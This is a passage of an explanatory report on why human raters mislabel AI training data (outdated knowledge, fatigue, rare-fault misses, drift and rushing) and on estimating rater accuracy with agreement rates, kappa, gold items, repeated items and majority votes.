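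Stale knowledge tends to produce correlated errors, which a majority vote won't correct. Hiring raters who trained in different years helps, partly because their disagreements can reveal outdated knowledge even when the majority is wrong. For example, three raters might have last studied a subject in 2010, 2018 and 2025 and learned nothing about it since. If a rule changed in 2021, the first two will outvote the third and the label will be wrong. But the split by year of training suggests that the rule changed between 2018 and 2025. A developer who records when each rater last studied the subject can look for splits like this and send those items to someone who will check a current source.

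### Stale answers in AI data and models

The clearest evidence that labels expire comes from stored answers to factual questions. SelfAware, a question set released in 2023, still lists China as the most populated country in the world, although India has overtaken it. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) took the questions whose answers can change from five such sets and compared the stored answers with what they could find online in July 2025. The stored answer no longer matched for 28% of these questions in SelfAware and 37% in each of TriviaQA and TruthfulQA.

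Most questions in these sets have answers that don't change, so the share of each whole set that had gone stale was much smaller, at about 3% of SelfAware, 1% of TriviaQA and 7% of TruthfulQA. These figures are approximate, because the automated search was right only about 90% of the time when people checked a sample.

Outdated answer keys penalise some models more than others. GPT-4o-mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 20% to 23% of the changeable questions in these three sets, compared with 11% to 15% for Llama-2-7B, an older and weaker model. An outdated key penalises a model only when it gives the current answer, so the model with more up-to-date information lost more marks. Researchers use these sets to test models, not to train them, but answer keys for training can become outdated in the same way.

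When a model repeats outdated guidance, it is much harder to tell whether a rater was responsible. Programming models often call deprecated functions, which a library's maintainers have told people to stop using and may later remove. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) cites work by Wang and others, who found that 25% to 38% of the relevant calls were deprecated across eight Python libraries. They attributed this to outdated knowledge stored in the models and a lack of current information about the functions when the models ran. According to *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), that knowledge likely comes from old code in pretraining. Such code is common because programmers often leave old calls in place. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites an estimate that they eventually replace only 22% of deprecated uses.

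A rater who writes a demonstration that uses a withdrawn function, or approves an answer that contains one, could add to the problem. These studies don't measure how much raters contribute, and a model could pick up all these habits from pretraining alone.

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions to medical recommendations. For each revision, the models were given the old recommendation and evidence from the guideline that had revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of its answers but fully incorporated it in only 77.9%. Many of the failures were omissions, such as leaving out who qualifies for a treatment. Qwen3-4B, a small model studied more closely, kept outdated content in 5.9% of its answers, which fell to 4.3% when it was instructed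 to prioritise the new evidence. Because the models were given both the old and new information, the experiment tested how well they used a text and can't show where they had learned outdated facts.

Models can know current medical guidelines better than earlier ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models with the same kind of question about current guidelines and earlier versions. The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the earlier versions as on the current ones.

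A developer can check its own raters for outdated knowledge by asking the model questions whose answers have recently changed, before and after each stage of training. If the model gives the new answer before supervised fine-tuning and the old one afterwards, the demonstrations are the most likely cause. If it gives the old answer both times, pretraining is the more likely source, though the demonstrations failed to correct the error.

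### What to do about it

The simplest remedy is to require raters to check a current source before labeling any item whose answer could have changed, and to record the source. Unlike a rule that raters skip items they are unsure about, this also catches mistakes when raters are confident. However, checking takes time, and raters paid by the task will be tempted to answer from memory unless their pay covers that time.

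Raters also need to know which of their old rules to drop. Caddick and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were told that some information was obsolete could concentrate on remembering the rest, and they suggest telling doctors explicitly when a standard is out of date. A project could give its raters a list of rules that have changed in the past ten years. The list alone is probably not enough, since Choudhry and colleagues note that printed materials and lectures do little to change how doctors practice. Repeated testing has much better support, so the project should also turn the list into gold items and show raters the correct answer and an explanation after each one.

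The instructions should name the version of the guideline, law or software library that raters are to apply. Otherwise two careful raters can disagree because they are using different versions. *GitChameleon 2.0* (2025), a set of programming problems tied to particular library versions, includes a task that requires a mathematical function found only in newer versions of the PyTorch library. With an older version, the programmer has to get the function from another library, SciPy. Without a version number, a rater can't tell whether an answer that uses PyTorch's own function will run.

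The named version of a guideline can itself be out of date. In *Updated recommendations*, a study of nine revised NICE guidelines, the median gap between versions was 7.2 years, long enough for many recommendations to become outdated. A rater who follows the official text may therefore reject an answer based on better, newer research. The official text is still a sensible standard for most projects because a reviewer can check labels against it, but raters should have a way to flag items where they think the guideline is outdated.

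Each label should include the date of the judgement and the source and version it was based on. When a guideline changes, the developer can find every label that relied on it. Without those records, the developer would have to search the whole dataset for the affected labels.

Some changes will go unnoticed, so labels also need an expiry date, after which someone checks them again or the developer stops using them. With the 10-year half-life from the earlier example, 5% of labels would be stale after about nine months and 10% after about eighteen. Labels on advice about new drugs should expire sooner, and labels on arithmetic don't need to expire. Some events should prompt an immediate check, even before the expiry date. The triggers that McFarlane and colleagues list for guidelines would also work for labels: a directly relevant new study, a change in law or policy, a drug's withdrawal or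 safety warning, and data showing that a disease has become more or less severe. For code, the equivalent is a new release of a library it uses.

Developers can re-check labels without rereading all of them. Jiang and colleagues used a language model to pick out the questions whose answers could change. In a sample of 150 questions that people also judged, the model missed none of these, though it flagged some others unnecessarily. In the SelfAware dataset, this left about 276 of 2,475 questions to check. The team's automated search for current answers made more mistakes, so a developer should use such a search to choose which labels a person reviews, and let that person make any corrections.

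## Limiting fatigue, inattention and shortcuts

A pharmacist who knows the current limit for paracetamol can still approve an answer that says 6 grams instead of 4. The pharmacist may be tired after rating nearly 200 answers that day, less attentive after a long run of correct ones, or rushing because the fee covers only a minute's reading. Better hiring and refresher courses won't prevent these mistakes, because the rater already has the knowledge. The mistakes depend on how the work is arranged, which whoever runs the project mostly controls.

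### Decline over a session and over a working day

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why British air crews were missing German submarines on their radar. He had observers watch a pointer move round a blank dial for two hours and report the rare times it jumped two steps instead of one. Detection fell steeply in the first half hour and more slowly after that (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*). Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

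Researchers still disagree about what causes the vigilance decrement, the decline in detection during a long watch. Observers may become worse at telling signals from non-signals, or they may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting one. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, trace this dispute to 1963 and add that some observers may stop looking. The cause matters to anyone who buys labels, because a rater who has become reluctant to report faults will miss more of them but raise fewer false alarms, while one who can no longer tell good answers from bad ones should stop for the day.

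Reading medical scans resembles rating more than watching a dial does, because every item needs a decision. Taylor-Phillips and Stinton (2019), in *Fatigue in radiology*, review experiments that compared radiologists' readings when they were fresh and when they were tired. In one, 40 radiologists and trainees looked for fractures before and after a normal working day. Their accuracy fell from 0.885 to 0.852 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guesswork. In another, which used chest scans, trainees' scores fell from 79% to 75%, but qualified radiologists showed no decline. Night work had a larger effect. Twelve readers scored 0.926 during the day and 0.806 on the morning after an overnight shift. Hospital records show a similar pattern for ten trainees who worked more than ten hours at a stretch. In the last two hours, 2% of their reports contained a major discrepancy with the final reading,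 compared with 1% earlier in the shift.

The largest study, though, found no loss of detection within a single session. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson et al., 2024) followed 360 experts who read the mammograms of 1.07 million women. The experts found cancers at the same rate just after a break as after reading 200 women's scans without one. They also raised fewer false alarms as they went on, recalling 4.66% of women for further tests at the start of a session and 3.24% by the 200th, and their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55.

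In part of the trial, two experts read the same batch in opposite orders, and both recalled fewer women as they went on, so easier cases late in the session can't explain the decline. The researchers think the experts became less willing to recall borderline cases, while their ability to see cancer stayed the same. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women found a similar shift. Over the first 100 cases, false alarms fell by 19%, but detected cancers also fell by 5%.

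Mackworth's observers had to keep up with the dial for two hours, while the breast-screening experts set their own pace and stopped when they liked. That difference may explain much of the contrast. For raters who also control their pace, the length of the working day and the hour of the night probably matter more than the minutes since the last break. But a person comparing chatbot answers may tire sooner than these experts, who had years of practice and knew that a missed cancer could kill someone.

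There is little direct evidence about fatigue in labelling. Henley and Piorkowski (2024) remark in the conclusion of *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* that annotators "begin showing signs of fatigue after an hour". Their experiment compared a new labelling tool with a spreadsheet. Ten people at a technology company labelled chatbot conversations for two 25-minute stretches, in sessions that lasted about 75 minutes with training and questionnaires. The paper reports no measurement of fatigue, and every participant completed more labels in the second stretch than in the first, so the remark is weak support for a one-hour limit.

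### Why raters miss rare faults

People also miss things because they seldom see them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Overall accuracy is almost useless for judging whether a rater catches rare faults. Suppose a rater checks 1,000 answers about medicines, and ten of them give a dangerous dose. If the rater misses three of the ten (30%) and raises no false alarms, the rater is still right on 99.7% of items. Someone who approves everything without reading misses all ten and scores 99%.

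Experts also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal work over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later reviewed the same 100 cases as a set and missed a much smaller percentage of the cancers than the hospital's readers had missed in routine work.

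*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before reporting one, but their ability to tell a target from a non-target did not measurably change. Professionals and novices did not differ detectably. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence, because small studies reported the largest shifts, a common sign that weaker results went unpublished. Wandering attention may also contribute. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an experiment with 60 people.

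Telling people after every item whether they were right makes the shift larger, because most of that feedback confirms there was nothing to find and people learn to expect nothing. Without feedback, the opposite can happen when people sort items along a continuum. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people widened a category as examples of it became rarer.

If chatbot ratings follow the same pattern, the errors raters make as a fault becomes rare will depend on the kind of fault. Raters checking for wrong doses will miss a larger share of them, while those checking for rudeness may start to mark curt replies as rude. The developer could then conclude that a model had not become more polite when it had.

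### Drift over weeks

Labelling projects often last for months. For *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) recorded the time of every label in a project that ran from mid-March to late May. Three undergraduate native speakers of Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, each labelled 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets, discussed their disagreements, and then worked through seven batches of 500. None could see the others' labels.

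The raters' kappa, an agreement score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.82 in the fourth, 0.64 in the fifth and 0.60 in the seventh. With five possible labels, two raters gave the same label to roughly 94% of tweets at the start and 68% at the end. Kappa for the whole project was 0.76, which counts as "excellent" on a common scale, so a buyer who saw only that figure would not have known that agreement had fallen.

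Most disagreements were between negative and neutral labels (1,448 conflicting pairs, compared with 420 between positive and neutral). Under the guidelines, a factual statement about a bad event was neutral and an explicit judgement was negative. Setswana commentary is often indirect or ironic, which makes the two harder to tell apart.

The raters sped up, but speed did not predict disagreement. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch. The raters sped up most between the first two batches, while agreement held steady, and agreement fell most sharply after their speed had levelled off. They spent about as long on tweets on which all three agreed as on the others.

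Agreement was most strongly related to the time between the first and last rater's label for the same tweet:

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1 to 60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

Abdulmumin and colleagues suggest that people who label a tweet at nearly the same time have similar energy and apply similar standards, but that when they label it further apart, the sessions in between shift those standards. They link the longer gaps to the university calendar. The fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines, and the seventh overlapped with preparation for the end of the semester.

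Another possible explanation is that the raters sometimes worked side by side. They typically took between 9 and 20 seconds per tweet, and all three labeled the same tweet within a minute 901 times, so they must often have started together and moved through the list at nearly the same pace. People in one room, or on one call, can discuss a hard tweet even when the software hides their labels. The pattern in the table fits this explanation better than gradual drift. If standards shifted slowly, agreement after half an hour should be almost as high as after half a minute, but kappa drops to 0.80 once the gap passes a minute and is no lower for gaps of up to a day. The group in the second row is small, but a drop this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

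The paper describes the raters as working independently, and nothing in it shows that they conferred. If they did confer, the 0.98 reflects their conversations, and the best estimate of their independent agreement is the average kappa of 0.68 on the other tweets.

The average time gap also rose from under a day in the first two batches to over 20 days in the seventh. Anything that lowered agreement between March and May, such as boredom or exams, would therefore make long gaps and low agreement appear together, even if the gap itself had no effect. Comparing short and long gaps within the same batch would help to separate these explanations, but the table pools all the batches.

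The early tweets may have been easier. The researchers checked two signs of difficulty and found little difference in agreement. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest, and it was the same whether or not software had ranked Setswana as the most likely language. Neither check would detect difficulty caused by irony. However, batches of 500 would be unlikely to differ much in difficulty if the researchers assigned tweets to them at random.

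As evidence of fatigue, Abdulmumin and colleagues report that raters began to give longer runs of identical labels, a pattern they call autopilot. The average run grew from 1.4 or 1.5 in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, most consistently for two of the three raters. But run length also depends on the mix of labels. If tweets are in random order, the average run is 1 divided by the chance that two neighbouring tweets have different labels, which gives 1.62 for the mix in the finished dataset. A batch that was 50% negative, 45% neutral and 5% positive would give 1.83 even if the rater read every word. The longer runs are a reason to check a rater's work, but they don't establish that anyone had stopped reading.

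Agreement fell a lot, and the cause is still unknown. Raters who confer can agree on the wrong label, and the tweets have no trusted answers to check against, so it is unclear whether accuracy rose or fell.

### Whether distress changes what raters prefer

Some raters spend their shifts reading about suicide, abuse and violence. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that prolonged strain changes which answers these raters choose. They expect strained raters to favour replies that acknowledge feelings at once, validate them without conditions and delay advice.

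Suppose, for illustration, that strained raters produce a fifth of the labels, and that strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more consoling of two replies. If the two replies would otherwise be equally popular, the more consoling one would win 53% of comparisons instead of 50%. Collecting more labels under the same conditions would not remove the extra 3 points.

Shared conditions would also make the result less precise than it would be with the same number of independent raters. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation within each group is 0.1, their labels carry about as much information as those of 48 independent raters. Nobody has directly measured that correlation among people who label preferences.

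The paper proposes a hypothesis and an audit method but does not measure human raters. Its evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people review violent or abusive posts, and the researchers say direct evidence about preference ranking is limited. Their audit would use the time of each label, the rater's identity and the share of the rater's recent prompts that were distressing. They would then check for changes in preference that remain after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the scoring rules.

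A company with its own raters could run a cleaner test by randomly assigning some to start with distressing prompts and others with neutral ones, then giving everyone the same comparisons. The company would need the raters' consent and would have to support them properly, but the result would show whether recent exposure to distressing prompts changes their choices.

### Deadlines, piece rates and chatbots

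In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than half of the workers who were given an estimated time per task said it was often too short for accurate work. Piece rates create similar pressure without a deadline, and the resulting label doesn't show how carefully the rater checked the answer. At $1 an item, a rater who spends four minutes checking each answer earns $15 an hour, while one who reads only the opening lines and decides in a minute earns $60.

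The Setswana study does not show that this pressure is harmless. The university paid its raters by the hour, so they had less reason to rush, and they probably sped up partly through practice. A deadline, by contrast, cuts short the checking of difficult items, which need the most time.

One shortcut is to have a chatbot do the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, September 2026) reports contractors' accounts of OpenAI trainers being dismissed for this. One contractor said it happened "all the time" and that, among thousands of workers, "tons" had been caught. Another admitted to it, explaining "I just needed a little boost", and shared what they presented as a termination letter citing problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which employed two of the contractors Cox interviewed, said its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately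 removes anyone it confirms has done it. These accounts establish that the practice occurs, but not how often.

The practice is older than these projects. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West repeated a summarising task on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. From keystrokes and a text classifier, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. The estimate is a poor guide to the rate among specialists today because it covers a single task that was easy to give to a chatbot, at a time when chatbots were new.

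Raters who use AI to do their work are difficult to catch. An internal document that Cox obtained tells reviewers not to use AI-detection tools because "They are not reliable." Reviewers instead look for repeated words, typical punctuation and very fast work, and must judge the overall pattern. They must also not tell the person they suspect what their reasons are, so that others don't learn what to hide.

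Even a fairly good reviewer would falsely accuse many raters. Suppose raters used AI for 100 of 1,000 written answers, and a reviewer spots 80% of these but also wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones. The reviewer flags 80 AI-written answers and 45 honest ones, so more than a third of the accusations are false. Speed is also a doubtful clue, since both the Setswana raters and the breast-screening experts became faster with practice. AI use is even harder to detect in preference labels, because raters click on a choice and write no text that a reviewer could inspect.

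Shared mistakes are better evidence that a rater is using a chatbot than writing style is. The project can run its gold items through several popular chatbots and record their mistakes. A rater who repeatedly makes the same unusual mistakes as one chatbot has probably been consulting it, though the project should still ask for an explanation before dismissing the rater.

This kind of cheating can also make a dataset look better, because raters who ask the same chatbot share its mistakes and agree more often. Random clicking, by contrast, lowers agreement. A contractor who had worked for several AI companies told Cox about either choosing outputs at random or deliberately picking the worst one. Other raters can outvote one such person if they judge the same items and are not doing the same thing.

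### Choices for whoever runs the work

The evidence doesn't support one correct session length. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend that breast-screening experts choose their own, citing a study of airport baggage screeners. In that study, screeners who worked for 20 minutes at a time found the same share of simulated threats as those who could continue for up to an hour and take breaks when they wanted. A project could adopt the more flexible arrangement, pay for short breaks so that raters take them, and limit the total hours in a day. Night shifts deserve particular caution. A project could also put safety-critical items early in a shift, which Taylor-Phillips and Stinton suggest as an idea to test.

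Watching for something that seldom happens may need more frequent interruptions. According to Klein and Feltmate, Mackworth found that a half-hour break, feedback on performance or even a telephone call could reduce or remove the decline in performance, but urging people to pay attention had no effect. In another early experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. A rater who spends the afternoon approving nearly identical answers may therefore benefit from a change of task, while a reminder to concentrate is unlikely to help.

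Abdulmumin and colleagues recommend that all raters finish a batch within a short window, such as 48 hours. This takes little effort and is probably worth doing, since it limits how far raters' standards can drift apart. Their other suggestion, live sessions in which everyone labels the same tweets together, is riskier. It may raise kappa because raters influence one another, and the project would then lose the independent judgements it pays several raters for. Live discussion belongs in training, on items the project will not count.

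Abdulmumin and colleagues also advise reporting kappa for every batch and repeating a small set of training items at the start of each new one. Repeated items help separate drift from difficulty. If agreement falls on new tweets but holds on the repeated ones, the new tweets are probably harder. Raters may remember the repeated items, so the project needs enough of them to rotate. Shuffling the whole dataset before dividing it into batches makes a change over time less likely to come from the material.

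The most relevant experiment on pay found that a bonus improved labeling much less than clear instructions did. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024) had 307 people label 100 photographs of building entrances as barrier-free or not for wheelchair users. One group received precise rules, for instance that a ramp must have a handrail. A second group received a less complete version of the rules, and a third was told only that a wheelchair user must be able to enter without help. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus on top of £4.50 if at least eight of ten randomly chosen labels were correct.

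Raters with precise rules got 85.6% right, those with incomplete rules 76.8%, and those with the vague standard 74.9%. The bonus changed overall accuracy by only about two percentage points (80.1% against 78.2%), and raters who could earn it took 27% longer per image.

The researchers had marked the photographs using the same precise rules they gave to one group of raters. A rater given the vague standard may have reasonably judged a ramp without a handrail to be usable and still been marked wrong. The gain in accuracy from the precise rules was largest on entrances that failed them, where it rose from 60% to 76%. The experiment shows that raters apply a developer's definition better when they are told what it is. It doesn't show that rules make people more attentive, and it provides little evidence about fatigue because sessions averaged under five minutes.

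The bonus may have had little effect because of its design. A rater who is right 78% of the time has about a 62% chance of getting at least eight of ten answers right. Raising accuracy to 80% increases that chance to about 68%, which adds only about 18 pence to the expected bonus. Basing the bonus on a larger random sample of answers would reward careful work more reliably. Hourly pay, or a piece rate based on how long careful raters take, would also give raters time to check their work.

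Pay can also direct attention to rare faults. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, unequal rewards helped people find rare targets, although rarity still influenced them more than reward did. A project could pay extra for each dangerous dose a rater reports, but only after a second person confirms it, since paying for every report would encourage false alarms.

The right attention check depends on the kind of error the project wants to catch. An instruction hidden in the text, such as "choose B for this item", catches someone who clicks at random but gives little evidence of whether a careful reader would notice 6 grams in place of 4. A check for that has to look like ordinary work and contain the same kind of fault. It should also be rare, because a test in which half the answers are faulty will overstate how well raters catch faults in ordinary work. The radiologists in the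 study by Evans and colleagues likewise did better when half of the cases showed cancer. If a rater sees 200 answers a day and two have real faults, adding four planted ones still keeps faults to about 3% of the work and gives the project 20 observations of that rater in a five-day week.

Planted faults are better for measuring attention than for improving it. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* calls the tendency to miss rare targets particularly stubborn. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports on seven methods of reducing it, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. A project could try such a burst at the start of a shift if a missed fault is much worse than a false alarm.

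A second independent rater is a sensible addition for the most serious faults. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case. If two raters each miss 30% of faults and their misses are unrelated, 9% of faults will be missed by both. The real figure will be higher when the same faults are hard for everyone. The second rater should not see that the first has approved the answer, because that could also make their misses overlap more.

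## Measuring the error rate and combining several raters' labels

How much a second rater helps depends on how often each rater is wrong and how often they make the same mistakes. A project can't calculate either number directly from its labels, because most items have no established right answer. It can estimate both, starting with checks that take little effort and moving on to those that need an expert's time.

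### Converting agreement into accuracy

The cheapest check is to give some items to two raters and count how often they choose the same label. The raters who produced training data for OpenAI's InstructGPT models agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022).

Two raters choosing between two answers agree when both are right and also when both are wrong, so 72.6% agreement doesn't mean they were right 72.6% of the time. If each is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². Setting this equal to 0.726 gives an *a* of about 0.84. For any agreement rate *A* of at least one half, *a* = (1 + √(2*A* − 1))/2. The conversion assumes that one answer really is better. Where raters differ only in taste, *a* measures how often a rater sides with the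 more popular taste.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons. If the two groups were equally accurate, each was right about 75.5% of the time. If the researchers were always right, the workers were right 63% of the time, and if the researchers were right 90% of the time, the workers were right 66% of the time. All three possibilities fit the data equally well, because one agreement rate can't determine two unknown accuracies. The sample was also small, at about 320 comparisons, which gives the agreement rate a margin of error of 5 points. Even the equal-accuracy estimate could therefore lie anywhere from 70% to 80%.

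Other details suggest that the workers were the weaker group. Anthropic had selected them for how well they wrote, without checking their labels, and didn't expect them to do much fact-checking. They often preferred replies with dead links. But researchers are not a perfect standard either. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another 73% of the time, about as often as the hired raters did (72%). The researchers reached about 95% agreement only on comparisons they had discussed.

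Shared mistakes raise agreement. Suppose two raters are each right on 80% of items. If their errors are independent, they agree on 68%. Now suppose half of each rater's errors fall on the same 10% of items, perhaps polished answers that leave out the warning about cold remedies. Each rater is still right on 80% of items, but they now agree on 82%, and the formula would overestimate their accuracy as 90%.

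Agreement sets an upper limit on accuracy. When two raters disagree on a two-way choice that has a right answer, exactly one of them is wrong. OpenAI's raters disagreed on 27.4% of items, so their average error rate was at least 13.7%, whatever the pattern of their mistakes. Agreement sets no lower limit on accuracy, because an item that both raters get wrong still counts as agreement.

OpenAI also hired a second set of raters, who produced no training data and took no screening test. They agreed with one another more often, 77.3% of the time. The higher rate could mean that they were more accurate or that they shared more habits.

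### Correcting for chance with kappa

Raw agreement is misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two raters check 1,000 answers for dangerous doses and each flags 50. They both flag the same 10, and each flags 40 that the other passes. They agree on 920 answers, or 92%, which sounds excellent. But two people who each flagged 5% of answers at random would agree on 90.5% (0.05² + 0.95²). Kappa measures how much of the possible improvement over chance the raters achieved:

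kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa here is (0.92 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or 0.16. If the two labels had been equally common, 92% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.84.

The meaning of an agreement rate also depends on the number of options. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the researchers agreed with the hired raters 38% of the time on one task and 46% on another. The raters were picking the best of four texts, so guessing would give 25% agreement. The kappas are therefore about 0.17 and 0.28, which is poor but better than chance. With two options, the same agreement rates would be worse than chance.

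When raters choose between two answers shown in random order, chance agreement is 50%, so kappa is 2*A* − 1, where *A* is the raw agreement rate. OpenAI's 72.6% agreement gives a kappa of 0.45, and Anthropic's 63% gives 0.26. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but not for shared mistakes, which raise both kappa and raw agreement.

Small samples make both measures unreliable. *RideWay* (2026), a test of AI agents, reports 78.3% agreement and a kappa of 0.658 between two human raters, based on 23 pairs. With so few pairs, the true agreement rate could plausibly be from 58% to 90%.

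### Testing accuracy with gold items

Gold items, with their trusted answers, measure accuracy directly. The main question is how many a project needs. If a rater's true accuracy is *a*, the 95% margin of error from *n* gold items is about 1.96 × √(*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*), which gives these numbers:

| Margin of error | Items needed at 80% accuracy | Items needed at 95% accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 points | 246 | 73 |
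| 3 points | 683 | 203 |
| 2 points | 1,537 | 457 |

Few projects can give every rater 246 gold items. A project that only needs its overall error rate can use fewer per rater by pooling the results. If twenty raters each label a different set of 25 gold items, the project gets 500 observations and a margin of error of about 3.5 points. If all twenty label the same 25 items, the estimate is much less reliable because it depends on how hard those items happen to be.

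Only gold items that contain a rare fault count towards the sample for measuring how often a rater misses it. If 20 dangerous doses are planted in a week's work, a rater who misses 14% of such doses on average still has about a 5% chance of catching all 20.

Gold items must also be as hard as the real work. *HREF* (2024), a test of how well models follow instructions, admitted raters who labelled at least nine of ten pairs correctly, but the pairs were chosen to be easy to tell apart.

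It is safer to draw gold items for testing raters at random from ordinary work, and have an expert answer them from a current source, than to use items on which several raters already agree. For *RMB* (2024), a test of reward models, three students compared pairs of answers, and the pairs on which all three agreed became a "golden set" for checking AI judges. As a test of raters, such a set would leave out contested items and treat shared mistakes as correct answers. If three raters are each 80% accurate with independent errors, only 1.5% of their unanimous labels are wrong. If half of each rater's errors fall on the same 10% of items, about 14% of the unanimous labels are wrong, and a rater who answers those items correctly will be marked wrong.

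### Repeating items

Showing a rater the same items twice gives an estimate of how often they lapse, without a trusted answer or a second rater. The agreement formula also applies to two choices by the same person. If a rater makes the same choice on 90% of repeated items, and departs from their usual choice only through random lapses, they lapse about 5% of the time.

Measuring how consistent raters are with themselves helps to explain disagreements between them. Suppose two people are each 90% consistent with themselves but agree with each other on only 72.6% of items. If lapses were the only cause of disagreement, they would agree on 90% of items, so they must have stable differences on about 22% of items. These could come from differences in knowledge, taste or how they read the instructions. A consistent rater can still be inaccurate, because raters repeat systematic errors too.

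Ghafouri and colleagues advise repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between so that the rater doesn't remember the first answer. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to the cost of a project with 10,000 labels at 50 cents each. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per rater enough to estimate consistency, but that is optimistic. With 20 repeats, a consistency of 80% has a margin of error of about 18 points, which is precise enough to identify only the most erratic raters. Dividing the 500 repeats in their estimate among five raters would give each rater 100 and cut the margin to about 8 points.

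In the PluriHarms dataset, 100 people scored prompts from 0 to 100 for how harmful it would be to answer them. Filtering out inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent raters also gave scores 13 points higher on average.

That filter assessed consistency using prompts grouped by theme, such as privacy, rather than repeated items. The researchers measured how widely each rater's scores varied within a theme compared with random samples of the same rater's scores, and kept the raters below the median. But prompts on one theme can differ greatly in harm. One might ask how to hide a phone number and another how to track a former partner. A rater who scores them 5 and 95 may be judging carefully but can rank as less consistent than someone who scores both 80. The filter may therefore have favoured people who treat a whole theme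 as dangerous, which could explain their higher scores.

Some of the reversals also occur because verdicts close to the threshold can flip with any change of panel. When the researchers simulated panels of five, 17 verdicts reversed with only the more consistent half of the raters, and 11 reversed with only the less consistent half. The paper doesn't explain how 17 prompts become 18.6%, so that percentage is less reliable than the general finding that the choice of raters matters.

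A second test compared scores for prompts that made nearly the same request in different words. On three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of raters' scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a reworded version, which is hard to defend. In another pair, one prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", while the other asks for detailed steps and drops that condition, so a rater has a reason to score the second higher.

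Inconsistent labels on similar prompts are evidence of error only if the prompts deserve the same label. The estimated rate also depends heavily on which pairs the researchers include. For the PRISM conversations, Ghafouri and colleagues report 19.9% in their main analysis and 54.9% in a check that used the same similarity threshold on a much larger set of pairs.

Identical items avoid this difficulty. One PRISM participant scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. None of these scores is a factual mistake, but a reward model can learn nothing useful from them.

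It is still unclear whether a project should drop its inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering improves a reward model. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out workers with low agreement rates did not help, and including even low-confidence labels was better than omitting them. A low score is a better reason to talk to the rater or check more of their work than to delete all their labels.

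### Majority votes when errors overlap

Once a team has a rough estimate of its raters' error rate, it can decide how many labels to collect for each item. The table compares two groups of raters who are each 80% accurate. In the first group, all errors are independent. In the second group, half of each rater's errors fall on the same 10% of items, and the rest are independent.

| Raters per item | Majority correct, independent errors | Majority correct, half of errors shared |
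| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.9% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 89.0% |
| 11 | 98.8% | just under 90% |

Adding raters cannot raise the second group's accuracy above 90%, because every rater gets some of the same items wrong. Using three raters still removes much of the random error, but adding eight more raises accuracy by only about 3 percentage points.

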